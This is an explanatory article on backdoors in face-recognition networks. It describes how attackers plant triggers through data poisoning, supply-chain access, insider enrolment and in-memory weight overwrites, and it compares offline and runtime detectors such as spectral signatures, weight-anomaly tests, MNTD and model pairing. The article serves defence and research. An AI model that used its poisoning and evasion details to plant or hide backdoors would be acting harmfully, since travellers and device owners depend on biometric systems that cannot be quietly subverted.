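# Detecting backdoors in face-recognition networks before deployment and at runtime

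## What a backdoor in a face-recognition network is

Face-recognition systems decide whether two images show the same person. They unlock phones and laptops, and automated border gates use them to compare travellers with their passport photographs. Each system relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts these weights during training on face images. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the weights. The network recognises people normally unless someone presents a trigger, a pattern or object the attacker chose in advance, in which case it misidentifies that person as someone else.

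Because the network works as expected the rest of the time, an ordinary accuracy test gives little sign of the backdoor. Researchers have therefore built offline tests, which examine a network before deployment, and runtime detectors, which check each image while the network is in use.

### From a face image to a match

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face-recognition systems, describes the usual steps in recognising a face. A face detector finds the face in the camera image and marks points such as the eyes. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face into a standard position, and an antispoofing network checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Finally, the face-recognition network itself turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the systems tested).

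When a person enrols, the system stores their embedding in a database. On a later visit it computes a new embedding and compares the two. A common measure is the cosine similarity of embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cosine distance, which runs from 0 to 2. The system declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer strangers through but turns away more of the people the system should accept.

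An open-set recognition system can enrol people who were absent from training, because it only has to compare their embeddings. A closed-set classifier has a fixed list of K identities; its final layer gives a probability for each, and the system picks the most probable one. Border gates and phones need open-set recognition because nobody knows at training time who will use them.

Most published research on backdoors in face recognition nevertheless treats the task as closed-set. In his doctoral thesis at the Swiss institute EPFL, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) considers this a gap. In his experience, closed-set networks train faster and with less adjustment, and several detection methods need the final layer that an open-set network lacks. Results on closed-set networks therefore may not hold for deployed systems.

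### Trigger, impostor and victim

The impostor is the person who presents the trigger, and the victim is the person the network misidentifies them as. A one-to-one backdoor works only for one chosen impostor, while an all-to-one backdoor works for anyone who presents the trigger.

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, write the act of adding a trigger to an image as a formula:

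x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is an image of the same size that contains the trigger pattern, and x' is the triggered image. The mask m, also of the same size, sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and 1 stands for an array of ones. Where m is 0, the original image stays unchanged, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the original image and 1.0 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.3 gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44.

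A mask of ones in one corner and zeros elsewhere produces a patch, such as a small checkerboard on the cheek. A mask with a low value everywhere spreads a faint pattern, which Le Roux and colleagues call a diffuse trigger, across the whole face. The formula assumes a fixed pattern, which some triggers, such as a smile, do not have.

To plant a one-to-one backdoor, the attacker copies the impostor's training images, adds the trigger to the copies and changes their label to the victim's name. The network then trains on the copies along with the unaltered images. It learns from the unaltered images to recognise both people correctly, and from the copies to place the impostor with the trigger next to the victim. Researchers call this data poisoning.

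Attempts to plant a backdoor of this kind often fail. Unnervik made 240 attempts on FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition network, with a different ordered pair of impostor and victim each time and a checkerboard as the trigger. He counted an attempt as successful only if the network scored at least 80% on each of four things: recognising people in general, recognising the impostor without the trigger, recognising the victim, and identifying the impostor as the victim when the trigger was present. The rates in his tables work out to 94 successes, or 39%. He added the second and third conditions, which are stricter than usual in this research, because some networks lost the ability to recognise the impostor or the victim, and losing one identity among ten thousand hardly changes the overall accuracy.

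When poisoning works, it reduces normal performance only slightly. With a large checkerboard as the trigger, the FaceNets that Unnervik and colleagues trained mistook the impostor for the victim in 98.74% of cases on average. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 84.39%, against about 86% for FaceNet without a backdoor. A small white square worked in only 39.35% of cases on average, and the rate varied greatly between networks. With the square, the network has to move the embedding just as far in response to a much smaller change in the image.

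### A worked example

Unnervik and colleagues illustrate the effect with two actors, Bruce Lee as the impostor and Rowan Atkinson as the victim, and a checkerboard as the trigger. The table gives the distances between embeddings in a backdoored network, and the threshold for a match is 0.25.

| Compared with | Atkinson | Lee | Lee with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
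| Lee | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Without the trigger, the network behaves correctly. Each man matches himself, at distances of 0.12 and 0.09, and the distances between the two men, 1.32 and 1.11, are far above the threshold. With the trigger, Lee's distance to Atkinson falls from 1.32 to 0.19, and the system accepts him as Atkinson. His distance to his own untriggered image rises from 0.09 to 0.87, so he no longer matches himself. In a network without a backdoor, the last column would look much like the one before it, because a checkerboard on the cheek gives little information about whose face it is.

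A threshold of 0.15 would have stopped this attack, but it would also have rejected more genuine users, because their distances vary with lighting, pose and age. Operators therefore cannot solve the problem just by tightening the threshold.

An all-to-one backdoor in an open-set system needs an extra step, because the victim must be in the database. In the attack that Le Roux and colleagues tested, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the insider's stored embedding, because the backdoor maps triggered faces to one region of the embedding space. The researchers planted such backdoors in five network designs by data poisoning alone, with success rates of up to 100%. They also tried an attack without an insider, in which a triggered face would match many people who had enrolled normally. This succeeded in at most 15.2% of cases when they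 tested the networks in isolation.

### How a backdoor enters through the supply chain

Few organisations build a face-recognition network from start to finish. Unnervik gives a typical sequence: one institution collects face images from the web and labels them automatically, a second trains a network on them and publishes it, and a third downloads the network, runs some performance tests and deploys it. Unnervik and colleagues name four openings for an attacker:

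- a third party provides or contributes to the training data
- an outside computing service runs the training
- the developer downloads a network that somebody else has already trained, and perhaps trains it further
- a malicious member of the development team interferes with the data or the training.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling a small part of the training data. When Le Roux and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned images, one image in 2,000 still gave a success rate of at least 99.5% on all seven of their test sets. At one in 10,000, the backdoor failed to form. They attribute this failure to training in batches, because the network loses what it had begun to learn about the backdoor when too many batches contain no poisoned image.

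Checking the labels does not reliably expose poisoned images. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) considers an attacker who can write to a biometric system's training data, leaves every label correct, and hides the trigger in something plausible such as make-up.

The organisation that deploys the network may never see the training data. A supplier can name the public dataset it used and leave out any images it added, and the recipient has no way to confirm that the disclosure is complete. Unnervik therefore assumes that the defender has only the finished network and that the attacker may have controlled every earlier stage.

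Further training by the recipient sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes activates one, though the evidence for both comes from outside face recognition. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) describes speech-recognition networks with a backdoor that one person's voice activates. Retraining one of them, Whisper, on ordinary audio almost eliminated the backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes an attack on general image networks that takes effect only after the recipient adapts the network. In one test, the trigger worked in 0.10% of cases before adaptation, no more often than in an unpoisoned network, and in close to 99% afterwards.

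### Whether it has happened

News and web searches up to early December 2026 found no publicly documented case of a backdoored face-recognition network in real use. The searches did not cover AI incident databases. In 2024, Unnervik knew of no case in any field of a backdoor in a network's weights outside the laboratory.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. If an attacker uses a backdoor only once, it leaves a single wrong match, which looks like any other recognition error. Unnervik and colleagues acknowledge that without thorough detection methods, one can only speculate about whether such attacks have happened.

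The known incidents on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of trained networks, involve malicious code or written instructions rather than backdoors in the weights. According to a Russian-language news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a researcher examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five that contained Windows malware or hidden instructions to run malicious code. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a counterfeit repository that installed password-stealing software and showed about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated that figure. These cases show that people do tamper with published models. An inspector can search the files for such code or instructions, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of somewhat different numbers.

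### Adversarial examples and presentation attacks

From the outside, a backdoor can look like an adversarial example, which is an input with a pattern that makes an unaltered network go wrong. The attacker searches for that pattern by optimisation, and researchers have printed such patterns on spectacle frames that let the wearer pass as a particular other person. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and then alters the network to respond to it. Any network may be open to adversarial examples, so a pattern that fools a network does not prove that somebody tampered with it. In one borderline case, which the research literature calls a trojan attack, the attacker computes a pattern that strongly excites one part of a finished network and then retrains the network to respond to it.

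A presentation attack puts a fake or altered face in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. It needs no access to the network either. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes an experiment in which face-detection software found a face printed on a T-shirt more than 99% of the time. A face-recognition system would probably match the printed face if the wearer hid their own.

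Many systems include presentation-attack detection, the antispoofing step described above, which looks for signs that the face is not real, such as the edge of a sheet of paper. But a live person can activate a backdoor while showing their own face, with a pair of glasses or a moustache as the trigger. Unnervik concludes that presentation-attack detection will not catch every such case, because the image may contain nothing false.

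A clean antispoofing network can stop some faces that carry a trigger. In one of the systems that Le Roux and colleagues assembled, such a network let through only about 20% of live faces with a digital patch, but 79.4% of those with a diffuse trigger. This protection is hard to rely on because it depends heavily on what the trigger looks like, and the attacker chooses the trigger.

The antispoofing network can also have its own backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues trained backdoored antispoofing networks that classified up to 100% of fake faces carrying the trigger as live. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) reports a similar attack through poisoned training data.

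### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered impostor images that the network matches to the victim. It measures how well the backdoor works, not how well a detector performs. For all-to-one attacks, Le Roux and colleagues instead measure how often the network matches two different people who both carry the trigger.

A detector has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of backdoor cases that it lets pass. Each case is a network in an offline test and an image in runtime detection. At a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, a runtime detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

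Publications name these error rates differently. Unnervik and colleagues count "harmless" as the positive result, so they report the false alarm rate as a false negative rate on clean images, and the miss rate as a false positive rate on triggered ones. Their miss rate also includes every triggered image, even any on which the backdoor did not work and there was little to detect.

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed backdoors. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoor case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmless networks score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two backdoored ones score 0.5 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of one harmless and one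 backdoored network, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high AUC does not guarantee a low miss rate at a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, so judging whether a detector is usable still requires both error rates.

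## A verdict on the network or a verdict on the input

An offline test judges a network, and a runtime detector judges an image. Let f be a face-recognition network and x an image from the camera. An offline test T returns one verdict on the network:

T(f) = clean or backdoored

A runtime detector R returns a verdict on every image that the network processes:

R(f, x) = accept or flag

The correct value of T depends only on the network. The correct value of R also depends on the image, because a backdoored network treats most images normally. For the backdoor from the earlier example, with Bruce Lee as the impostor and a checkerboard as the trigger, the correct verdicts are:

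| Network | Offline test | Runtime detector: Lee without the trigger | Runtime detector: Lee with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | accept | accept |
| Backdoored | backdoored | accept | flag |

The checkerboard has no special effect in a clean network, so flagging Lee there would be a false alarm. To score their detector, Unnervik and colleagues showed triggered faces to networks without a backdoor and counted every flag as an error. A runtime detector has to recognise that a backdoor has activated, not just that a face has an odd pattern on it.

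The names vary between publications. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, call the two kinds pre-deployment and post-deployment techniques. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, sort defences by whether they work on the input data, the model or the training dataset. Work on the training dataset is a separate task, described below.

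### How offline tests and runtime detectors compare

During an offline test, no attacker is there to present the trigger, so the tester has to reconstruct it or find some other trace of a backdoor, without knowing whether the network has one. Unnervik remarks that the outcome therefore depends on how ingenious the test is. At runtime, the attacker has to present the trigger to activate the backdoor, so the detector only has to register the trigger's effect. But the detector may get only one chance, because a single missed image can let the attacker through.

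Once an offline test is finished, the operator can decide whether to deploy the network, but a runtime detector has to stay in place for as long as the network is in use.

Offline tests and runtime detectors also tend to need different access. White-box access covers a network's weights and internal activations, while black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. Most offline tests need white-box access, so they can't be used if the supplier offers the network only as an online service. Some runtime detectors need only black-box access, but all of them must be built into the live system so they can examine each image before the system acts on a match.

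An offline test has to run only once per network, but it can take a long time. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that one such test, Neural Cleanse, needs more than eight days for a classifier with 250 classes, because it searches for a trigger for each class in turn. If the time grows in proportion to the number of classes, a network trained on the 10,575 identities that Unnervik used would take about eleven months. Yu and colleagues' own test, DFBScanner, takes about a millisecond, but it examines only the final classification layer, which an open-set network lacks.

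A runtime detector needs less computation at a time than a pre-deployment check, but repeats it for every image. Model pairing, the method of Unnervik and colleagues, runs a second network on each image and compares the two embeddings. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, the second network runs at least 10,000 times a day, and each run has to finish while the traveller waits.

A positive result from an offline test applies to the whole network. The operator can reject the network, look for another supplier or try to repair it. Li and colleagues list two further tasks for a repair: identifying the trigger and removing the backdoor. If the result was a false alarm, an operator who rejects the network loses a sound one.

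A runtime flag applies to one image. The operator can send that traveller to an officer and keep the image, which may show the trigger. With model pairing, the networks' disagreement also points to two identities. One should be the impostor and the other the victim, but the method does not determine which is which.

A single flag is weak evidence about the network. The gate in the earlier example raises about 100 false alarms a day, and catching one attacker adds only one genuine flag. Yu and colleagues also write that runtime detectors often have difficulty distinguishing an activated backdoor from an ordinary low-confidence mistake.

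### Eleven methods compared

Unnervik's thesis lists eleven detection methods in a table, and the paper on model pairing has almost the same table. Among the offline tests, Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and FeatureRE try to reconstruct the trigger. MNTD and weight anomaly detection compare the suspect network with reference networks. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned training images. Among the runtime detectors, STRIP, NIC and SentiNet examine a single network, while model pairing compares two.

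| Method | Type | Open-set evaluation | Needs training data | Needs clean data | Needs clean reference networks | Needs white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | offline | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Activation clustering | offline | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Neural Cleanse | offline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| DeepInspect | offline | no | no | no | no | yes |
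| MNTD | offline | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weight anomaly detection | offline | no | yes, clean part only | no | yes | yes |
| FeatureRE | offline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| STRIP | runtime | no | no | yes, to alter the input | no | no |
| NIC | runtime | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| SentiNet | runtime | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model pairing | runtime | yes | no | thesis: no; paper: yes | no | no |

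Model pairing is the only method in the table, runtime or offline, with an evaluation on open-set recognition. The text of the thesis mentions two such methods, although its table marks only one. The other may be weight anomaly detection, which Unnervik singles out because it does not use the network's outputs and so does not depend on their type.

The paper's and the thesis's versions of the table differ on whether model pairing needs clean data. The paper's "yes" fits the procedure better, because Unnervik and colleagues used about 13,000 ordinary face images to train the component that makes the two networks' embeddings comparable, and also set the alarm threshold on clean images. These images need no names and do not have to come from either network's training data. The only other difference between the tables is that the paper uses "online" where the thesis uses "runtime".

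The table lists "no" for model pairing in the column for clean reference networks because the second network it needs does not have to be clean. The title of the DeepInspect paper describes the method as a black-box framework, but both versions of the table list it as needing white-box access. Unnervik's reason is that methods of this type compute gradients through the whole network to measure how the output reacts to small changes.

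### Looking for poisoned images in the training set

Both versions of the table list spectral signatures and activation clustering as offline tests because they run before deployment. But their immediate result is a set of training images that look poisoned, which they identify using the training set D and a network trained on it. The developer then removes those images and trains again.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the whole suspect dataset. For each label, they then proceed as follows:

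1. Record the network's internal representation of every image with that label, a vector R(xᵢ) from one of the later layers.
2. Compute the average R̂ of these vectors and subtract it from each of them.
3. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
4. Give each image the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images that the developer expects.

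The method works if the poisoned images form a small group far from the rest, because the gap between the groups then largely determines v. Tran and colleagues prove that a cut-off along v misplaces less than a share ε of either group if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the images with one label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. A smaller poisoned group has to lie farther from the rest, with the averages about 11σ apart for a poisoned share of 5% and about 24σ apart for 1%.

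Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. Adding 250 poisoned images to one category was enough to make the network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. After they removed the images the method flagged and retrained the network, that rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels because only the trained network had amplified the difference between clean and poisoned images.

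Activation clustering also starts from a network trained on the suspect data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason that the network labels a clean image by the usual features of its class, but gives a poisoned image the same label because of the features of its original class plus the trigger. They record the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per image and divide the images under each label into two clusters.

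The algorithm always produces two clusters, so the developer must decide whether one of them is poisoned. A quick check is to compare their sizes. Clean labels tended to split roughly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while a label with 15% poisoned images usually split 85 to 15. A slower check, the most reliable in the experiments, is to retrain the network without one cluster and see whether it assigns the missing images to their stated label or to another one. On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned images, the clustering separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.61% for clustering raw pixels.

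The size comparison can fail on face data. In the one-to-one attack that Unnervik describes, the attacker copies all the impostor's training images into the victim's class. If each person has 35 images, the victim's class ends up with 70, half of them poisoned. Two equal clusters would then look like the normal split of a clean label. The proof for spectral signatures also assumes that the poisoned share is below half.

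Both methods suit a developer who collects data from outside but trains the network in-house. A buyer cannot rely on them, because a supplier can leave the poisoned images out of the data it discloses. The buyer could still compute scores and clusters, but only for images that the backdoored network handles normally, so a reassuring result would not show that the network is clean. Guo and colleagues also mention attackers who edit the weights after training, in which case there may be no poisoned images.

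Unnervik observes that fewer recent detection methods rely on the training set. Methods that rely on it are still used where developers control training. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to networks that process program code.

### Three borderline cases

A tester could run a runtime detector on a set of images before deployment and reject the network if the detector raises more than a certain number of flags. This is an offline test because it ends with one verdict on the network. As with most offline tests, the difficulty is that the images have to include the trigger and, for a one-to-one backdoor, the impostor wearing it. Unnervik and colleagues found that ordinary images received virtually the same scores from model pairs with and without a backdoor. The number of flags would be about the same in either case, so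 the tester couldn't use it to tell whether the network had a backdoor. The researchers could test their detector on activated backdoors only because they had planted the triggers themselves.

An offline test repeated after every update gives a verdict on each version of the network, but it is still not a runtime detector because it doesn't examine the images that arrive between runs. Repetition is still useful, since an update can introduce a backdoor, and some backdoors take effect only after the recipient adapts the network. But the test has to be fast enough, and one that takes eight days cannot keep up with weekly updates. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about model-sharing platforms, which have to check thousands of updated models.

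An attacker can also write a backdoor into a running system after the network has passed its test. Li and colleagues describe an attack called Live Trojan, in which malicious software finds the network's weights in the computer's memory and overwrites selected ones. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that plants a backdoor in a 200-class network in 73.3 milliseconds. The verdict "clean" may be correct for the network that the tester examined, but it does not apply to the altered network that is now making the decisions.

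Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy would expose such a change, even if nobody understood what the new weights did, but it might not expose a change to the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of backdoors built into network structure, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a small malicious sub-network at deployment. It escaped notice and worked every time the trigger appeared. A runtime detector has the advantage of examining f′ as it operates, but an attacker who can write to the system's memory may be able to alter the detector as well.

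## Offline tests that compare the suspect network with reference networks

Someone who downloads a face-recognition network normally has no trusted clean copy to compare it with, but they can train their own reference networks. Many suppliers publish the network's architecture and name a public dataset as its training data, and Unnervik suggests checking that claim by repeating the training. Any undisclosed poisoned images do not matter, because the reference networks need only the clean part of the data.

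Repeating the training does not give exactly the same weights, because the training images arrive in random order and suppliers rarely disclose every setting. The tester therefore trains several clean networks and checks whether the suspect network differs from them more than they differ from one another.

### The weight-anomaly test

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, turn this idea into a test with six steps:

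1. Train a number of networks on the clean dataset, with the same architecture as the suspect.
2. Choose a layer and divide its weights into vectors.
3. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most and discards the others.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the shortened vectors. This describes the places where clean vectors lie as a set of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread.
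5. Treat the suspect's layer in the same way and calculate how probable its vectors are under the mixture.
6. Declare the network clean if the result is above a threshold, and backdoored otherwise.

Unnervik and Marcel examined the FaceNet layer that produces the embedding. It turns 1,792 numbers into 512, so its weights form a table of 512 rows and 1,792 columns. They call the columns, which are vectors of 512 numbers, the forward view, and the rows, which are vectors of 1,792 numbers, the backward view.

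The probability of one vector xⱼ under the mixture Λ is

P(xⱼ | Λ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ωᵢ · 𝒩(xⱼ | μᵢ, Cᵢ)

where N is the number of clouds and ωᵢ is the weight of cloud i. 𝒩 is the height of the bell curve with centre μᵢ and spread Cᵢ at the point xⱼ. A vector close to the centre of a cloud gets a high value, and one far from every cloud gets a value near zero. The score of the whole network is the product over all its vectors:

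P(network | Λ) = Πⱼ P(xⱼ | Λ)

Multiplying the values assumes that the vectors are independent of one another.

Suppose, for example, that each vector is a single number and the clean networks produce two clouds of equal weight, centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A suspect network with the vectors 0.5 and 9.8 scores about 0.0086. If a backdoor has moved the second vector to 7, the score drops to about 0.0001.

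### A perfect score in the first experiment

Unnervik and Marcel used CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of 494,414 images of 10,575 people. They trained 30 clean FaceNets and 22 backdoored ones. Each backdoored network had a one-to-one backdoor with a random pair of impostor and victim. They mainly varied the trigger in 11 of the backdoored networks and its position in the other 11.

All 52 networks started from the same published weights. The researchers then trained only the embedding layer and a small normalisation layer. They trained the networks on a closed-set task, but an open-set system also keeps the layer they examined.

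In an earlier trial, Unnervik took two clean networks, one VGGFace and one LightCNN, trained them further on data that included poisoned images, and measured how much their weights changed. Most of the change was close to the output. He does not report a matching run on clean images alone, so part of the change may come from the extra training itself rather than the poisoned images.

For the main experiment, the researchers fitted the mixture to 18 clean networks and kept the other 12 for testing. Principal component analysis shortened the forward vectors from 512 numbers to 76 and the backward vectors from 1,792 to 297, while keeping 95% of the variation. They then chose the number of clouds with a standard statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. Of the 12 values they tried, the best were 1,792 for the forward view and 512 for the backward view, in each case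 the number of vectors in one network. Apparently, each vector had its own position, which was the same in every training run.

The test separated the clean networks from the backdoored ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 for both groups of backdoored networks in both views.

An AUC of 1.0 means only that some threshold would have separated the clean networks from the backdoored ones in this test. Unnervik and Marcel did not fix a threshold in advance, because they had too few networks to set some aside for that purpose. Even if a threshold chosen beforehand had correctly classified all 12 clean and all 22 backdoored test networks, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 22% and the true miss rate as high as 13%, each at the 95% confidence level.

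The test may also have partly picked up a difference in training, not just the backdoor. When training the backdoored networks, the researchers gave extra weight to errors on the impostor and the victim, and a clean network has neither.

Starting from the same weights probably helped as well. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so two networks trained from scratch can compute the same thing with their neurons arranged differently. The weight-anomaly test ignores the order of the vectors, but not the order of the numbers within each vector. Networks that start from the same weights largely keep the same arrangement, so their vectors are easy to compare.

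Outside face recognition, Huster, Lin and colleagues (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024) trained a simple classifier directly on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks. It worked well on networks adapted from a common original, but the basic version sometimes did little better than guessing on networks trained from scratch. Sorting the weights by size first removed the effect of neuron order and greatly improved the results on those networks. On networks with a common original, sorting made the results slightly worse because it discarded useful information about position.

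If a downloaded face-recognition network has no known ancestor, the tester would have to train the reference networks from scratch. The experiment with FaceNet did not cover this case.

### Weaker results when more layers change

In his thesis, Unnervik repeated the experiment under less favourable conditions. He used ArcFace, a common method for training face-recognition networks. It adds a classification layer, called the ArcFace head, which developers normally discard after training. He also let training change the last convolution layer, which detects visual patterns and comes before the embedding layer.

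He trained 193 clean networks, fitted the mixture to 135 of them and tested it on the other 58. He also trained 60 networks with a checkerboard or a small white square as the trigger. He kept only the 18 that scored at least 80% on general recognition, on the impostor without the trigger and on the attack. Of these, 11 used the checkerboard and 7 used the square.

| Layer | View | Clouds in the mixture | AUC |
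|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolution layer | one vector per filter | 256 | 0.78 |
| Embedding layer | forward | 256 | 0.55 |
| Embedding layer | backward | 16 | 0.57 |
| ArcFace head | forward | 128 | 0.63 |
| ArcFace head | backward | 2,048 | 0.45 |

With this number of networks, each AUC has a sampling error of about 0.06 to 0.08, by a standard approximation. Only the convolution layer is clearly above chance, and Unnervik calls even that result mediocre. The embedding layer gave a perfect score in the first experiment but was close to useless in this one. The low value for the backward view of the ArcFace head may be partly due to a poor fit, because his computers could handle at most 2,048 clouds and the criterion still favoured more.

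Unnervik suspects that a backdoor's traces spread through the network when training can change more layers, though he did not test this separately. In the first experiment, the network had to learn the backdoor almost entirely in the layer he examined. In the second, training could distribute the change across more layers, leaving less of it in any one.

The embedding layer also differed from the one in the first experiment. Capturing 95% of the variation among forward vectors now took 471 of the 512 possible directions, up from 76. The best number of clouds fell from 1,792 to 256, so individual vectors no longer had recognisable positions. Unusual vectors are harder to notice when the ordinary ones are so spread out.

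The way the test combines its scores may add to the problem. Unnervik expects only a few vectors to serve the backdoor, while the rest handle normal recognition. In the small example above, moving one vector changed the logarithm of the score by about 4.5. But in a clean network, each vector's contribution to that logarithm varies by about 0.7. With 1,792 independent vectors, the total would vary by about 30, so a change of 4.5 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation among clean networks, and Unnervik also wonders whether it discards the directions in which the backdoor stands out.

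A shortage of reference networks is unlikely to explain the drop, because the second experiment used 135 instead of 18. Weak backdoors cannot explain it either, because the networks where the attack failed had been removed. But the training method and the set of trainable layers both changed between the two experiments, so the results do not show which change mattered more.

The contrast suggests that the first result depended on knowing where the attacker's changes were. A real tester does not know this, and an attacker who trains the whole network has no reason to confine the backdoor to one layer. The tester could examine every layer, but would then need a rule for combining the scores. A clean network could also look anomalous if its supplier used an undisclosed learning schedule or altered the training images in an unusual way. Unnervik's remedy is to vary these settings among the reference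 networks, which requires more reference networks and widens the range of weights that count as normal.

### Learning from clean and backdoored examples

The weight-anomaly test is trained only on clean networks. A tester can also plant backdoors in some of the reference networks and train a classifier to distinguish them from the clean ones. *TrojAI*, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, has run a long series of competitions based on this method. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), describes weight analysis with such classifiers as a powerful approach.

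The differences that these classifiers find can be hard to interpret. Huster and colleagues tested whether larger weights indicate a backdoor in image classifiers from one of the competitions, since a backdoored network might need them to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weights distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones no better than chance, but a classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately reached an accuracy of 64%.

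Meta neural analysis applies the same idea to a network's outputs, so it needs only black-box access to the suspect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, call their version MNTD. It works as follows:

1. Train 2,048 clean networks on a small clean dataset.
2. Train another 2,048 networks with randomly chosen backdoors. Each has its own trigger pattern, position, transparency and target class, and its own share of poisoned images, between 5% and 50%.
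3. Feed the same ten inputs, called queries, to every network and join each network's ten outputs into one long list of numbers.
4. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to decide from this list whether a network has a backdoor.
5. Feed the ten queries to the suspect and pass its outputs to the meta-classifier.

The queries start as random noise. During step 4, the tester adjusts them together with the meta-classifier so that the outputs of clean and backdoored networks differ as much as possible. The tester can do this because they own the reference networks and have full access to the weights. The queries do not have to contain the attacker's trigger, because the method relies on a backdoor also causing small differences in how the network responds to other inputs.

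Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. For comparison, they also trained a version on clean networks only. The table shows some of the AUC values.

| Task and type of trigger | Trained on clean networks only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, patch | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), patch | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), faint pattern | 0.74 | 0.95 |
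| Spoken commands, short sound | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use, altered readings | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews, added phrase | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

Xu and colleagues' full version averaged about 0.97 over the nine combinations they tested. The version trained only on clean networks worked on some tasks and failed on others, and they could not explain why. This inconsistency is relevant to the weight-anomaly test, which also learns only from clean networks, although it examines weights instead of outputs.

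To achieve this improvement, MNTD needs 4,096 reference networks for a single task, about 16 times as many as Unnervik trained for his second experiment. Xu and colleagues reduced the computation by using small networks and only 2% of the original training data. These networks were often much less accurate than the suspects (39% against 61% on CIFAR-10), but the meta-classifier still worked. It is unknown whether a similar shortcut would work for a face-recognition network with thousands of identities. Once trained, the meta-classifier can check any number of suspects for the same task with ten queries each.

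MNTD also relies on the unknown backdoor being similar enough to those in the reference networks for the meta-classifier to recognise it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their random choice of backdoors does not cover every kind, but they report good results on several kinds it left out, including backdoors that send each class to a different wrong class. The tester can add examples of a new kind of backdoor and retrain the meta-classifier, but only after learning that this kind exists. A version of MNTD with a randomly chosen component reached an AUC of about 0.90 against an attacker who knows the method and tries to evade it.

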